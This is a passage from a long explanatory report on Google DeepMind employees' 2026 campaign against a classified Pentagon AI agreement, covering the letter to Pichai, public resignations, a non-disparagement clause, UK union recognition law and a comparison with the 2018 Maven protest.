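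On 1 April, after a week of trying to reach Hassabis through managers, Turner messaged him directly. Hassabis told him to have two senior members of Google DeepMind's policy staff evaluate the framework. They did not answer at first. When Turner reminded them, one referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited by the framework but said he would not hear back for months. Turner pointed out the Pentagon's July deadline and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but got no reply. He wrote in Transformer that Google signed the agreement a few weeks after he had sent Hassabis the framework.

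Turner admits that the silence may have had a legitimate reason. Google was negotiating a secret contract, and its policy staff may not have been free to discuss it with a researcher. But Hassabis had asked for an evaluation and, as far as Turner knows, never received one.

Throughout March, senior managers told Turner not to worry, saying that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he expected the leaders to accept one, citing the company's government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases. He doesn't think he convinced anyone. The managers may well have believed what they said, but employees who trusted them had little reason to join a campaign.

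### The letter to Pichai

On Monday 27 April, employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600 signatories from Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions. They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. Other outlets gave slightly lower totals. For example, The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported 580.

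"As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power," staff wrote, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They added that the systems make mistakes, and argued that "trust us" would be the only safeguard on a classified network. They concluded that Google could be sure of avoiding serious harm only by turning down all classified work.

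This demand was simpler than Turner's, and Google could have met it without auditors or a review body. It was also much broader and would have ruled out translating secret documents and helping to shoot down incoming missiles, both of which Turner's framework allowed. Turner thought it set the limit in the wrong place but signed anyway because he preferred it to having no limit.

Within hours, The Information reported that Google had made the deal. Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* covered both the letter and the reported agreement. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) dates the signing to that Monday, after the letter came out. The two sides must have settled nearly all the terms by then, so the letter came too late to influence those terms.

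Turner found out about the agreement at 11:45 that night from a group on Signal, a messaging app, and says that Google never announced it internally. A week later, a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company had never clearly told staff that it was negotiating a contract or had signed one, and that many colleagues still did not know about it. Some had not heard of the letter, which had about a thousand signatures by then.

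Sofia Liguori told Bloomberg, according to IBTimes UK, that the company had answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, but that "it's all left very broad". This made it hard for employees to object to particular terms. They could oppose classified work in general or propose their own terms, as Turner did, but they did not see what Google had agreed to until it leaked. The researcher who spoke to Nolan hoped that staff could now use their "little leverage" to win at least more transparency.

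### What the campaign achieved

Judging by the agreement's reported terms, staff did not get any binding limits into it, but they may have delayed it. On 26 February, Turner was reading reports that Google was close to a deal, and Google took another two months to sign one. He believes the brief caused a snag in the negotiations, and that he deserves some of the credit for recruiting Dean and nearly half of the other signatories from Google DeepMind.

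The New York Times article shows that the brief worried some officials, but the passages Turner quotes do not mention a delay. Negotiations over secret networks can take two months for many reasons, and the Pentagon was also in a lawsuit with another supplier at the time. The brief probably made some officials warier of Google, but there is little evidence that it changed when Google signed and none that it improved the terms.

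Even if Google had adopted Turner's framework, the Pentagon would probably have refused the terms, given how it had treated Anthropic. Emil Michael, who had led the talks with Anthropic, later called the agreements with Google and other companies a "counterstatement" to that dispute. He evidently valued the companies' public support for lawful use as well as their models.

Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have refused his terms and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He replies in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google could then have walked away. He adds that if Google had shown its independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a second company's defiance could have encouraged the rest of the industry.

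He may concede slightly too much. OpenAI's contract apparently guarantees against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon was not opposed to every limit. But accepting a neutral auditor and a supplier that could suspend service within 72 hours would have been a much larger concession. The framework would have been more useful for showing Google's leaders which requests to refuse than for persuading the Pentagon.

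If Google had walked away, its staff would have avoided work they objected to, but the Pentagon would still have had models from other companies. A coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic could have achieved more, because the Pentagon would have struggled to punish or replace all three at once, but the companies would have had to form it before OpenAI signed on 27 February, one day after Turner's post. Google could still have joined Anthropic in refusing after that, and the Pentagon would have found it harder to punish two companies than one.

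The campaign also never tested Turner's theory about irreplaceable staff. As far as Turner knows, he never persuaded Dean to make the threat the plan depended on, and nobody else of similar importance is known to have told Pichai before the signing that they would leave over the agreement.

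## Who resigned in 2026, and what came of it?

In 2026, at least four Google employees publicly resigned over the company's military work. René Mayrhofer and Alex Turner announced their departures in June, and Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left in October. All four objected to the 2026 agreement for different reasons, and some had objections that went well beyond it. Others left anonymously, so the total is unknown. None of the departures changed the agreement. Their clearest effect by December was a reported plan to rewrite a clause in Google DeepMind's employment contracts.

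| Person | Job | Left | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| René Mayrhofer | Director, Android platform security | Announced in June | Google's management had lost its ethical bearings |
| Alex Turner | Safety researcher, Google DeepMind | June | The agreement put no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance |
| Andreas Kirsch | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Early October | Trust in a company's leaders is no substitute for governance |
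| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer, Google DeepMind | 20 October | Google worked for the American and Israeli militaries, and was racing to build general-purpose AI |

### René Mayrhofer

Mayrhofer was in charge of platform security for Android. Collins reported on 12 June that Mayrhofer said "Google management has lost its moral compass" and that his decision to leave had become "unavoidable". According to Hive Security, a small blog that summarised Business Insider's reporting, he thought classified work for "any lawful government purpose" was incompatible with his role.

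The blog added that it had no evidence of Google's systems running autonomous weapons. Mayrhofer could object without such evidence because Google had replaced explicit prohibitions with looser language and then taken on more sensitive military work.

Mayrhofer was the most senior of the four and the only one from outside Google DeepMind, so his departure showed that the anger had spread beyond the lab. It probably did little to hamper Gemini, though, because he worked on phone security.

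### Alex Turner

Turner had worked on Google DeepMind's safety team for more than two years. When the press revealed the agreement in April, he wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent it, and called its terms "shameful", Fortune reported. He resigned in June and published his essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, in July. In a summary of the essay, he wrote that the lab had broken "its founding promise" by selling AI to the military without restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying".

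He can't have expected his resignation to change much, because his campaign had started from the view that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers left. He wrote that he could not stay in good conscience, and admitted that he could not claim "I defied and then I won."

Much of Turner's essay argues against people who stay. Researchers who dislike what their AI company is doing often say they can do more good with a "seat at the table". Turner asks what they have done with it. Hassabis was at the table for every contract Turner describes, and the reported terms of the 2026 agreement contain no binding concession to the staff who objected. Turner thinks the agreement may have been the clearest ethical test the Gemini project will ever face. If insiders could not win one enforceable term then, he doubts they will win one later.

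Turner also argues that staying can do harm. Several Google executives had signed the 2018 pledge not to support autonomous weapons. He says each signatory who stayed showed governments and employers that people like them will not act even when someone crosses their clearest line, which makes their next promise less credible.

Hassabis had defended the change in Google's principles by saying the company needed to work with democratic governments. Turner grants, for the sake of argument, that democracies will lose to authoritarian states without autonomous weapons. Even then, he writes, Google could have supplied its models for some military uses and refused others, and if it had no choice about signing, it could still have lobbied Congress for legal safeguards.

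Turner's argument against staying at Google to influence its decisions is weaker than he makes it sound, because nobody knows what the company would have signed if the people he criticises had left earlier. He concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse. Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone contest in February also suggests that people inside the company can sometimes stop a project. But judging by the reported terms, the agreement Google signed could hardly have been much worse on weapons and surveillance.

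His point about credibility is harder to answer, because anyone can see who signed the pledge and who stayed. But it applies only to people who made a public promise, and most of Google's staff had not made one.

Turner concludes that society cannot rely on principled people to stand firm under pressure. That conclusion supports new laws more than it supports further resignations, but Turner also has little hope that Congress will pass them.

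### Andreas Kirsch

Kirsch, a research scientist, publicly criticised the agreement as soon as it came out, then stayed for another five months. He called its restrictions "meaningless weasel words" written for publicity and said he felt "incredibly ashamed" to be associated with the laboratory, according to Nolan. Turner had made much the same complaint about the contract's wording.

The title of Kirsch's essay, *Trust is not Governance*, points to a broader problem. People who trust a company rely on the judgement and good intentions of whoever runs it, while governance requires rules that someone other than the decision-maker can enforce. A company can have excellent leaders and poor governance, and nobody may notice until the leaders change or come under pressure.

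The ethics board that Google had promised came to nothing, by Kirsch's account, and Hassabis instead tried to build trust with Google's leaders. In March 2026, senior managers likewise asked for trust when they assured Turner that there would be no "all lawful use" deal. Staff could not check this assurance, which turned out to be wrong.

Hassabis objects to formal structures, and told his biographer that he doubted such a board would act well "when it came to the crunch". OpenAI's experience supports him. Its board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving.

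Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, but also has shares in the company, friends among its managers and a self-image that depends on the company. An executive can also give in privately. A formal structure may not prevent a bad decision, but it can make one much harder to hide. When OpenAI's board failed, everyone knew within days, whereas many people at Google DeepMind did not know about the 2026 agreement a week after the company signed it.

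Trust in a leader also depends on the leader staying in the job. In January, Hassabis had vouched for Google's position on military work, but by August he no longer ran the laboratory, and his successor reported directly to Pichai. One engineer told Nolan that many colleagues were upset about losing both Hassabis and some of their separation from Alphabet. Google replied that the laboratory would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

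That month Google was also moving its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported concerns that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. Those concerns may be exaggerated, since a team outside the laboratory might find it easier to criticise the laboratory's work. But Google could move the team without anyone else's consent, and a truly independent body would have had some protection against that.

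Written rules are not enough by themselves. Google wrote down its weapons promise in 2018 and deleted it in 2025. If governance is to depend on more than trust, someone outside Google's management, such as a court, regulator, customer or independent board, must be able to hold the company to its rules.

### Sofia Liguori

Liguori, an Italian living in London, had begun to doubt her employer before the 2026 agreement. Her doubts began when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, and they concerned both her own part in Google's work and Google's effect on the world. She told Biddle that she could not stay with an employer whose work would contribute to killing, or whose technology would make it "easier to escalate the brutality of war".

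Liguori was especially worried about speed. She told Steinhorn that Google DeepMind's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of an automated "kill chain", in which software can make decisions that kill people within seconds. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* (2026) also described rapid targeting as a central worry of the researchers who had resigned.

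Liguori's objections in her resignation letter went beyond the two contracts. She wrote that she no longer believed the laboratory's technology would "have a net positive impact on society". Liguori, who had joined Google DeepMind to work on electricity grids, described a world in which AI helps to decarbonise grids, cut waste and protect ecosystems, and called it a fantasy.

She thought the real world would turn out differently because of both the technology and the society that would receive it. Google and its rivals were racing to build "general purpose AI", which serves whoever has access to it, unlike a program that only routes power through a grid. And she thought that racing to deploy AI agents into society at this moment in history was "a terrible idea" and would "definitely be a net evil".

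The argument about the technology is good, because researchers can't choose which of Gemini's customers benefit from their work. But it doesn't show that the harm will outweigh the good. To show that, one would have to weigh military uses against medicine, science and everything else people do with these models. Many of Liguori's colleagues share her view of the contracts but remain hopeful about the technology. Staff wrote "We want to see AI benefit humanity" in their April letter to Pichai, which IBTimes UK quoted.

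Biddle contrasted Liguori with the many researchers who had left AI companies because they feared AI might one day turn against humanity. Liguori's letter was about what people would do with AI that obeyed them. Her concerns also differed somewhat from Turner's, though both resigned over military work. Turner had proposed terms under which Google could help shoot down missiles. A contract on those terms would have done nothing about Nimbus, and little in Liguori's letter suggests it would have kept her at the company.

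No single concession from Google would therefore have satisfied all four. Google could have met many of Turner's demands by redrafting a contract. Addressing the problem in Kirsch's title would have meant giving up some control over its own decisions, and satisfying Liguori would have meant reconsidering what it was building. Liguori asked less of her colleagues. She urged them to "stay human" in the face of military work, and she had supported their attempt to form a union.

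### Staff who left without giving their names

According to EconoTimes, the BBC reported in October that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. The Israeli news site ynet carried a similar account on 22 October. Wolman's *Google Deepens Its Ties With the Military, and Its AI Researchers Leave in Protest* (2026), published in Hebrew, described a group of resignations at Google DeepMind with more to come, and said employees feared that criticising the company would damage their careers. It appeared within a day or so of the BBC's report and may partly repeat it, so the two should not count as independent confirmation.

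Neither EconoTimes nor ynet gave a total for resignations over military work, and it's difficult to see how anyone outside Google could work one out. People who resign don't have to tell their employer or a journalist why. Those who stay in the industry may also keep their reasons private because they need a reference or might want to return to Google. The company knows how many people have left, but it has not published how many left over military work and might not know.

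Many departures also had more than one cause. Besides poaching and the lure of shares in laboratories about to go public, employees told Nolan about exhaustion. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Someone in that position might also dislike the Pentagon contract and be unable to say which reason made them leave.

People's next employers are only a rough guide to why they left. OpenAI had accepted similar terms from the Pentagon, so the agreement can hardly explain a move there. Anthropic had refused them, and it hired John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had all worked on AlphaFold. But Anthropic was also about to go public, and none of the three is known to have linked the move to military work, so counting them as protesters would be a guess. The four people in the table are still an undercount, because Axios had reported by August that multiple employees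 had publicly tied their resignations to the agreement.

### Jeff Dean's departure

Dean's exit on 5 August does not belong on the list of resignations over military AI. After 27 years at Google, he left with several colleagues to found a company in which Google will invest, Axios reported. Google would be unlikely to invest if he had left in protest. According to Turner, Pichai had tried to keep him.

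The Pentagon agreement may have made Dean more willing to leave, though Google had signed it more than three months earlier and no public evidence connects it with his decision. He had signed both the 2018 pledge and the brief supporting Anthropic, and had said publicly that AI for the mass surveillance of Americans was the last thing he wanted.

Turner had believed that losing Dean would be a disaster for Google. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% that week, according to Fortune, but the news about Dean came out within minutes of the news that Hassabis was giving up daily control of the laboratory, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the fall. Even if Dean's departure hurt Google, it put no pressure on the company over its Pentagon agreement, because he had not said, at least in public, that changing the agreement would persuade him to stay.

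### A lifelong ban on criticism

When Liguori resigned, she also published the terms of Google DeepMind's employment contract for researchers. The contract contains a non-disparagement clause that, according to Steinhorn, bars researchers for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. Liguori told Steinhorn that criticism is not disparagement. She looked into the contracts at other leading AI laboratories and found none as restrictive.

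A non-disparagement clause is broader than an ordinary duty of confidentiality. Confidentiality stops a former employee from revealing secrets, such as the design of a model or the text of a classified contract. A former employee can break a non-disparagement clause without revealing any secrets, for example by telling a newspaper that the company was wrong to sign a publicly known contract.

Hirschman observed that managers may have to guess why people leave. A clause like this leaves the public and the remaining staff guessing too. If ten researchers resign over the same contract and nine keep quiet because they can't afford a lawsuit, the press will report one resignation, and colleagues who were thinking of leaving will believe that almost nobody agrees with them. This may have happened at Google DeepMind, but nobody knows how often, since the clause would hide the evidence.

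The clause did not silence everyone. Kirsch criticised the agreement while he was still employed, and Liguori published the clause itself. Turner campaigned and voiced criticism openly, although he worked in California and may have had a different contract. Google DeepMind is not known to have taken legal action against any of them. But such a clause can work without a lawsuit, because the possibility of one is enough to deter people who are short of money or dislike publicity. Those who spoke out were probably among the hardest to frighten.

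Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, these clauses cannot stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which roughly means reporting, in the public interest, a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's safety. The rules are stricter for people who go to the press than for those who tell their employer or a regulator. A researcher whose only objection is that a lawful contract is immoral may have no protection.

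On 1 December Steinhorn reported that Google DeepMind was looking to amend the clause in contracts that staff had already signed. She credited Liguori's campaign for the plan but did not say who had told her about it. Google has not announced the plan, and no major news outlet is known to have confirmed it.

OpenAI set a precedent in May 2024. It had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement terms and had threatened the shares of those who refused. Within days of the press finding out, it backed down and released most former staff from the terms. A company loses much less by dropping such a clause than by giving up a customer, and defending the clause in public is embarrassing. If Google DeepMind also drops such terms, people who left quietly in 2026 may explain why they left, and the number of protest resignations may become clearer.

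### Google's response and the position in December

Google has not treated the departures as a reason to reconsider the agreement. When Nolan asked about the losses at Google DeepMind in August, a spokesperson said that people regularly move between technology companies and that Google focused on attracting people who shared the laboratory's mission. After the October resignations, EconoTimes noted that Google says it applies oversight to its public-sector work.

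The staff who resigned were mostly worried about what would happen on classified networks after Google signed. The oversight Google has described addresses that worry only if it covers those networks, and the reported terms of the agreement don't provide for that.

Hiring people who share the mission could also make future protests less likely, because replacing critics with recruits who are comfortable with military work leaves fewer employees to object. Anyone who has joined Google DeepMind since April could have read about the Pentagon agreement before accepting the job. Hirschman warned that an organisation may lose its best critics when people leave, but Google's managers may not regard that as a loss.

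By early December, Google DeepMind had a new head, its responsibility team had moved to another division, and its London staff were waiting for a vote on a union. Employees told Steinhorn that bad publicity might have made managers more cautious with the organisers. The company was reportedly preparing to let former staff criticise it more freely. The 2026 agreement was still in force, and Google had not announced new limits on how the Pentagon could use Gemini or restored its promise on weapons.

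## Can a union at Google DeepMind win a say over military work?

Staff at Google DeepMind can probably win a say over military work only if Google agrees to give them one. British law can force an employer to negotiate with a union over pay, hours and holidays, but not over which customers it serves. On 12 November 2026, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee to start the process that leads to compulsory recognition at the London laboratory. By early December, the staff had not voted.

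### Why some staff wanted a union

The Maven protesters had no union in 2018, and unions are still rare in their line of work. Steinhorn cites American figures for union membership of 3.7% in computing and mathematical jobs, against 10% in other industries. The protesters relied on petitions, which a company can legally ignore. In spring 2026, Google signed the Pentagon agreement despite a petition, two open letters and Turner's draft contract terms.

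A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, that a union could restore some of the leverage staff once had. The researcher wanted "a seat at the table" in ethics reviews, in deployment decisions, or even on Alphabet's board. But the researcher did not think staff had ever had very direct leverage, and said they had won by pointing out problems and making controversial projects too troublesome to continue.

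The union drive began in February 2025, before the 2026 agreement, when Google dropped its promise on weapons, according to Bot Mutiny, which relays WIRED's reporting. Two organisers told Steinhorn that the Israeli military's use of Google DeepMind's technology in Gaza prompted much of the drive, though one of them joined because of a broader worry about AI in the hands of authoritarian governments, including the American one. The two unions may have tried to organise at the company before. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists an earlier application by them concerning Google UK Limited. Whichever staff it covered, the application had not led to recognition by May 2026, when Google said that neither Google DeepMind nor Google UK recognised a union.

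The organisers want Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries and to restore its 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal* also lists stronger protection for whistleblowers among the demands. An employee writing in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* mentions assurances about redundancies caused by automation, a more traditional union concern.

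Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported in May that Google DeepMind employees around the world were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini.

### From the first request to the application

The Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, one of Britain's largest unions, ran the drive. The CWU organises technology staff through a branch called United Tech and Allied Workers. In early May the two unions wrote to Google asking for voluntary recognition and gave it ten working days to answer. The CWU said that 98% of its members at Google DeepMind had backed the request.

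That figure is weak evidence of support among the rest of the staff. People who have already joined a union usually want their employer to recognise it, and the CWU did not publish how many members had voted. Google correctly said there had been no general vote to unionise.

On 19 May, Google rejected voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Acas is a publicly funded service that helps employers and unions settle disputes. The CWU welcomed the offer. Reuters reported that the two sides had 20 working days to talk, or longer if both agreed.

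The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that Google had left them to its human resources and labour relations staff, "who dealt with it as an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a Google DeepMind spokesperson, said the company respected employees' right to make an informed decision about joining a union, had listened to supporters and opponents, and had "acted in good faith from the outset". Neither side has published a record of the meetings, so outsiders can't tell which account is fairer.

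The unions applied to the committee on 12 November, about two weeks after new rules on recognition cases came into force. The rules help the unions, but the unions have not said whether they waited for them.

### How a union wins recognition

The committee's guide, *Statutory Recognition*, covers applications received from 30 October 2026, so it applies to this one.

A union first defines a bargaining unit, the group of workers it wants to negotiate for, and asks the employer for recognition. If the employer refuses or talks fail, the union can apply to the committee. A panel of three takes the case, made up of a chair, someone who has represented employers and someone who has represented workers.

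The panel normally has ten working days to decide whether to accept the application. It checks, among other things, that at least 10% of the workers in the unit belong to the union. If the employer disputes the union's figures, an official compares the union's list of members with the employer's list of staff, without showing either side the other's list. Only people who were in the unit on the day the application arrived count towards the membership tests or can vote, so Google could not dilute the union's support by hiring.

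Next, the two sides have 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. If they can't, the panel normally decides within another ten. Its first priority is a unit compatible with effective management, but it also considers both sides' views, the workers' jobs and locations, and the drawbacks of many small units.

Disputes over the bargaining unit can delay a case. The CWU's technology branch is also seeking recognition for the UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The two sides could not agree on the representation of managers, so the committee scheduled a hearing for late October, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). The size of the unit at Google DeepMind is uncertain. Bot Mutiny puts it at roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn puts it at 1,200 people in the London office.

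If more than half of the unit belongs to the union, the panel normally declares the union recognised without a ballot. The panel must still hold a ballot if it thinks one would be good for industrial relations, or if it has reason to doubt that many of the members want the union to bargain for them. If half of the unit or less belongs to the union, the union must win more than half of the votes cast in a secret ballot. If it loses, it cannot apply again for the same group, or one much like it, for three years.

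The Employment Rights Act 2025 made recognition easier to win. Two changes took effect on 6 April 2026, according to a government notice, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Unions no longer have to show at the start, through petitions or similar evidence, that most of the unit is likely to support recognition. The government also scrapped a rule that at least 40% of everyone in the unit had to vote yes. The Act lets ministers cut the 10% membership test to as little as 2%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Will the Employment Rights Act mean a new dawn for trade unions* (2026), but the committee's guide still gives it as 10%.

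Under the later changes, in force since 30 October, neither side may use threats, dismissals or bribes to influence the outcome once the panel has accepted an application. A union that complains about such tactics no longer has to prove that they changed anyone's vote. If an employer breaks these rules and then disobeys an order to put things right, the committee can recognise the union without a ballot.

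The table gives the numbers for both reported sizes of the unit, assuming that exactly half of the staff vote.

| | Unit of 1,000 | Unit of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Members needed to apply | 100 | 120 |
| Members normally needed to win without a ballot | 501 | 601 |
| Yes votes needed in the ballot | 251 | 301 |
| Yes votes needed under the rules before April 2026 | 400 | 480 |

In a unit of 1,000, the unions could now win by 251 votes to 249. Under the old rules they would have lost even with 399 votes to 101, because not voting in effect counted as voting no. The organisers told Steinhorn that they hope more than half of the office will vote. They could win with a much lower turnout, but Google could more easily dismiss a union that only a small minority had voted for.

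The unions had not published their membership figures when they applied. They asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, which suggests that they either lack majority membership or don't want to rely on it.

On the day of the application, the organisers emailed all UK staff that they expected a ballot in the coming months. On 1 December, Steinhorn wrote that the vote would come "soon", but gave no date. If each stage took the full time in the guide and the panel granted no extensions, the ballot would come about 70 working days after the application, in late February 2027. It could come much sooner if Google and the unions quickly agreed on the unit.

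### Google's agreement with Prospect

Another union, Prospect, announced an agreement with Google on 2 November, ten days before the DeepMind application. The agreement allows Prospect to recruit but does not grant it recognition. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that Prospect can contact Google's more than 7,000 UK staff and hold sessions about union membership in the company's offices. The union hopes to sign up enough of them to seek recognition later, and then to negotiate over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI at work. Its reported aims do not include military contracts.

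The agreement is weak evidence that Google has become more favourable to unions. Since 30 October, unions have had a general legal right to enter workplaces to recruit, and employers that keep refusing can face fines of up to £500,000. Google told Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, that it made the agreement "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation". Such agreements last at most two years, and the Central Arbitration Committee can set the terms if an employer and a union can't agree on them, according to Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026).

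Prospect's agreement does not block the DeepMind application, but a recognition agreement could have, because the committee can't accept an application if another union already has the right to bargain for even one worker in the unit. The committee must also reject both applications if two unions apply for overlapping units and both have enough members. Prospect is not known to have applied for recognition at Google. If it applied for a unit that included Google DeepMind's staff before the committee accepted the application from the CWU and Unite, the committee might have to reject both.

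### What a recognised union could bargain over

Google DeepMind now argues that its staff can bargain over pay and conditions such as holidays and hours, but not over which contracts or technologies they work on, according to the employees who spoke to Steinhorn. Its spokesperson had already described the request narrowly in May, saying the company had declined to recognise the unions "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", as quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

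When the committee imposes recognition, the wording of the law favours the company. The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines collective bargaining in these cases as "negotiations relating to pay, hours and holidays". It expressly sets aside the broader definition it uses elsewhere, which includes the allocation of work between employees and so could plausibly cover a right to refuse a project.

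The unions might try to interpret the three permitted subjects broadly, for example by arguing that negotiations over pay include the pay of someone who turns down a project. Even if that worked, staff would gain a say only over the penalty for refusing a project, not over the project itself. The committee can impose a bargaining procedure that the courts will enforce, but Google could follow it and still reject every proposal.

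A voluntary agreement could go further. Under the Act, collective bargaining also covers any other subjects the employer and the union agree to bargain over. They can agree before or after the Central Arbitration Committee recognises the union, so Google could still agree to discuss military work after losing a ballot. Employers sometimes settle once a case has begun. The committee recorded 19 voluntary agreements in 2025–26, up from 17 the year before.

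If Google agreed to recognise the unions now, it could not end that recognition on its own for three years. Google rewrote its AI Principles without needing anyone's consent. A promise in the recognition agreement could be harder to drop, depending on how the two sides worded it.

Of the unions' demands on military work, the right to refuse projects is probably the easiest for Google to accept, because it concerns an employee's own duties without changing the company's contracts. The organisers particularly want it to cover technology that lets militaries automate killing. It would protect a researcher asked to adapt Gemini for choosing targets, but would do less for one who improves Gemini for all customers, including militaries. Protecting the second researcher would mean letting people refuse much of the laboratory's ordinary work, which Google is unlikely to accept.

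An independent ethics body would be harder to win because Google would have to share control over its decisions. Ending the military contracts would be harder still, because the managers who negotiate with London staff do not run Google Cloud.

Even a union limited to bargaining over pay, hours and holidays could offer to accept lower pay in return for the right to refuse projects. Well-paid researchers may care more about that right than about their next rise. They could also threaten to strike, but British law protects strikers only when the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. A strike for the right to refuse projects would have a reasonable claim to that protection, but a strike to make Google abandon the 2026 agreement would have a much weaker one, because the dispute would be over whom Google sells to.

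## Did Google's staff have less power in 2026 than in 2018?

Google's staff as a whole had less power over military contracts in 2026 than in 2018. A far smaller share of them protested, Google had made it harder for objectors to reach their colleagues, and it had fired people who protested against other government contracts. The leading AI researchers were an exception because Google needed them more than it had needed almost anyone in 2018, but few of them are known to have used that advantage before the company signed.

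### How many people protested

Alphabet (2018) reported 85,050 employees at the end of March 2018. The Maven letter had nearly 4,000 signatures by mid-May (4.7% of the workforce) and eventually nearly 5,000 (5.9%). Eight years later, Alphabet (2026) reported 194,668 employees. About 600 of them (0.3%) had signed the April letter to Pichai when it came out, and about a thousand (0.5%) had signed a week later.

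| | Maven, 2018 | Google DeepMind letter, 2024 | Pentagon agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Nearly 4,000 by mid-May, nearly 5,000 in the end | Nearly 200 | About 600 at first, about 1,000 a week later |
| Workforce | 85,050 | About 4,000 (the laboratory only) | 194,668 |
| Share who signed | 4.7% to 5.9% | About 5% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Resignations | About a dozen, before the decision | No count | At least four in public, all after the decision |
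| Open protest before Google decided | About 13 weeks | No decision announced | About 9 weeks |
| Outcome | Google let the contract lapse | The contracts continued | Google signed |

The weeks are counted from when objectors first appealed to large numbers of colleagues, which was late February in both 2018 and 2026. TIME reported that about 5% of Google DeepMind's staff signed the 2024 letter, which implies that the laboratory had about 4,000 people.

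Google's growth explains only part of the fall in the share of staff who signed. The workforce more than doubled between the two protests, which alone would have cut the share by a little over half. But the number of signatures also fell by four-fifths.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2026 protesters, because the Maven letter circulated for about three months before Google decided. By one organiser's account, the Maven letter passed a thousand signatures in its first 24 hours. That was 1.2% of the workforce, about four times the share who had signed the April 2026 letter when it came out. The gap between the later totals is much larger, at more than elevenfold.

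Besides the April letter, Google employees also signed a joint letter with OpenAI employees supporting Anthropic's red lines. Fortune (2026) counted nearly 900 signatures from the two companies, and Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* later put Google's share alone at nearly 1,000. Nobody has published how many people signed both letters. If nobody did, about 2,000 Google employees protested in writing, which is still only 1% of the workforce.

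Many employees never had the chance to sign the April letter. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues did not know about it because "there is no internal communication about this at all". In 2018, staff could hardly have missed the company-wide debates on Maven. The 0.5% includes only people who heard about the letter and were willing to sign it, so the share who agreed with it could be much larger.

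Opposition was also much stronger in some parts of the company than others. Staff who work with Google's AI systems made up most of the signatories in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). Alex Turner's petition in February collected about 250 names from Google DeepMind and Google Research in a day or two. That is well over 0.5% of their staff, because the two groups together employ far fewer than 50,000 people. If Google DeepMind still had about 4,000 staff, 250 would be 6% of them, though the laboratory has probably grown and some of the names came from Google Research. The protest may therefore have been nearly as widespread among the people who build Gemini as the Maven protest was across the whole company.

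It is also difficult to say how many signatures are enough, although a large protest plainly helped in 2018. On 14 May that year, nearly 4,000 people had signed the Maven letter and a dozen were resigning, but Gizmodo wrote that the pressure seemed to have done little to sway Google. The company gave way 18 days later.

### Harder to reach colleagues

The Maven protesters did much of their organising on Google's own software. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to the project in an internal blog post, according to an account on the AI Now Institute's website, and others discussed it on the company's internal social network and meme board. Google has since restricted most of these channels.

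Google wrote its first explicit rules for internal discussion groups in June 2018, the month it published the AI Principles. 9to5Google, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the rules limited offensive language and personal attacks and that staff who broke them could face discipline.

In August 2019 Google went further and told employees not to have "disruptive" conversations. Bloomberg's *Google Doesn’t Want Staff Debating Politics at Work Anymore* (2019) reported that it was also creating a team of moderators and a tool for flagging problem posts. Business Insider said the tool would work with a single click on any internal channel. Axios' *Google curbs politics at work with new guidelines* (2019) pointed out that the rules did not ban political talk outright. Google said it was responding to "a year of increased incivility" and that employees wanted clearer rules.

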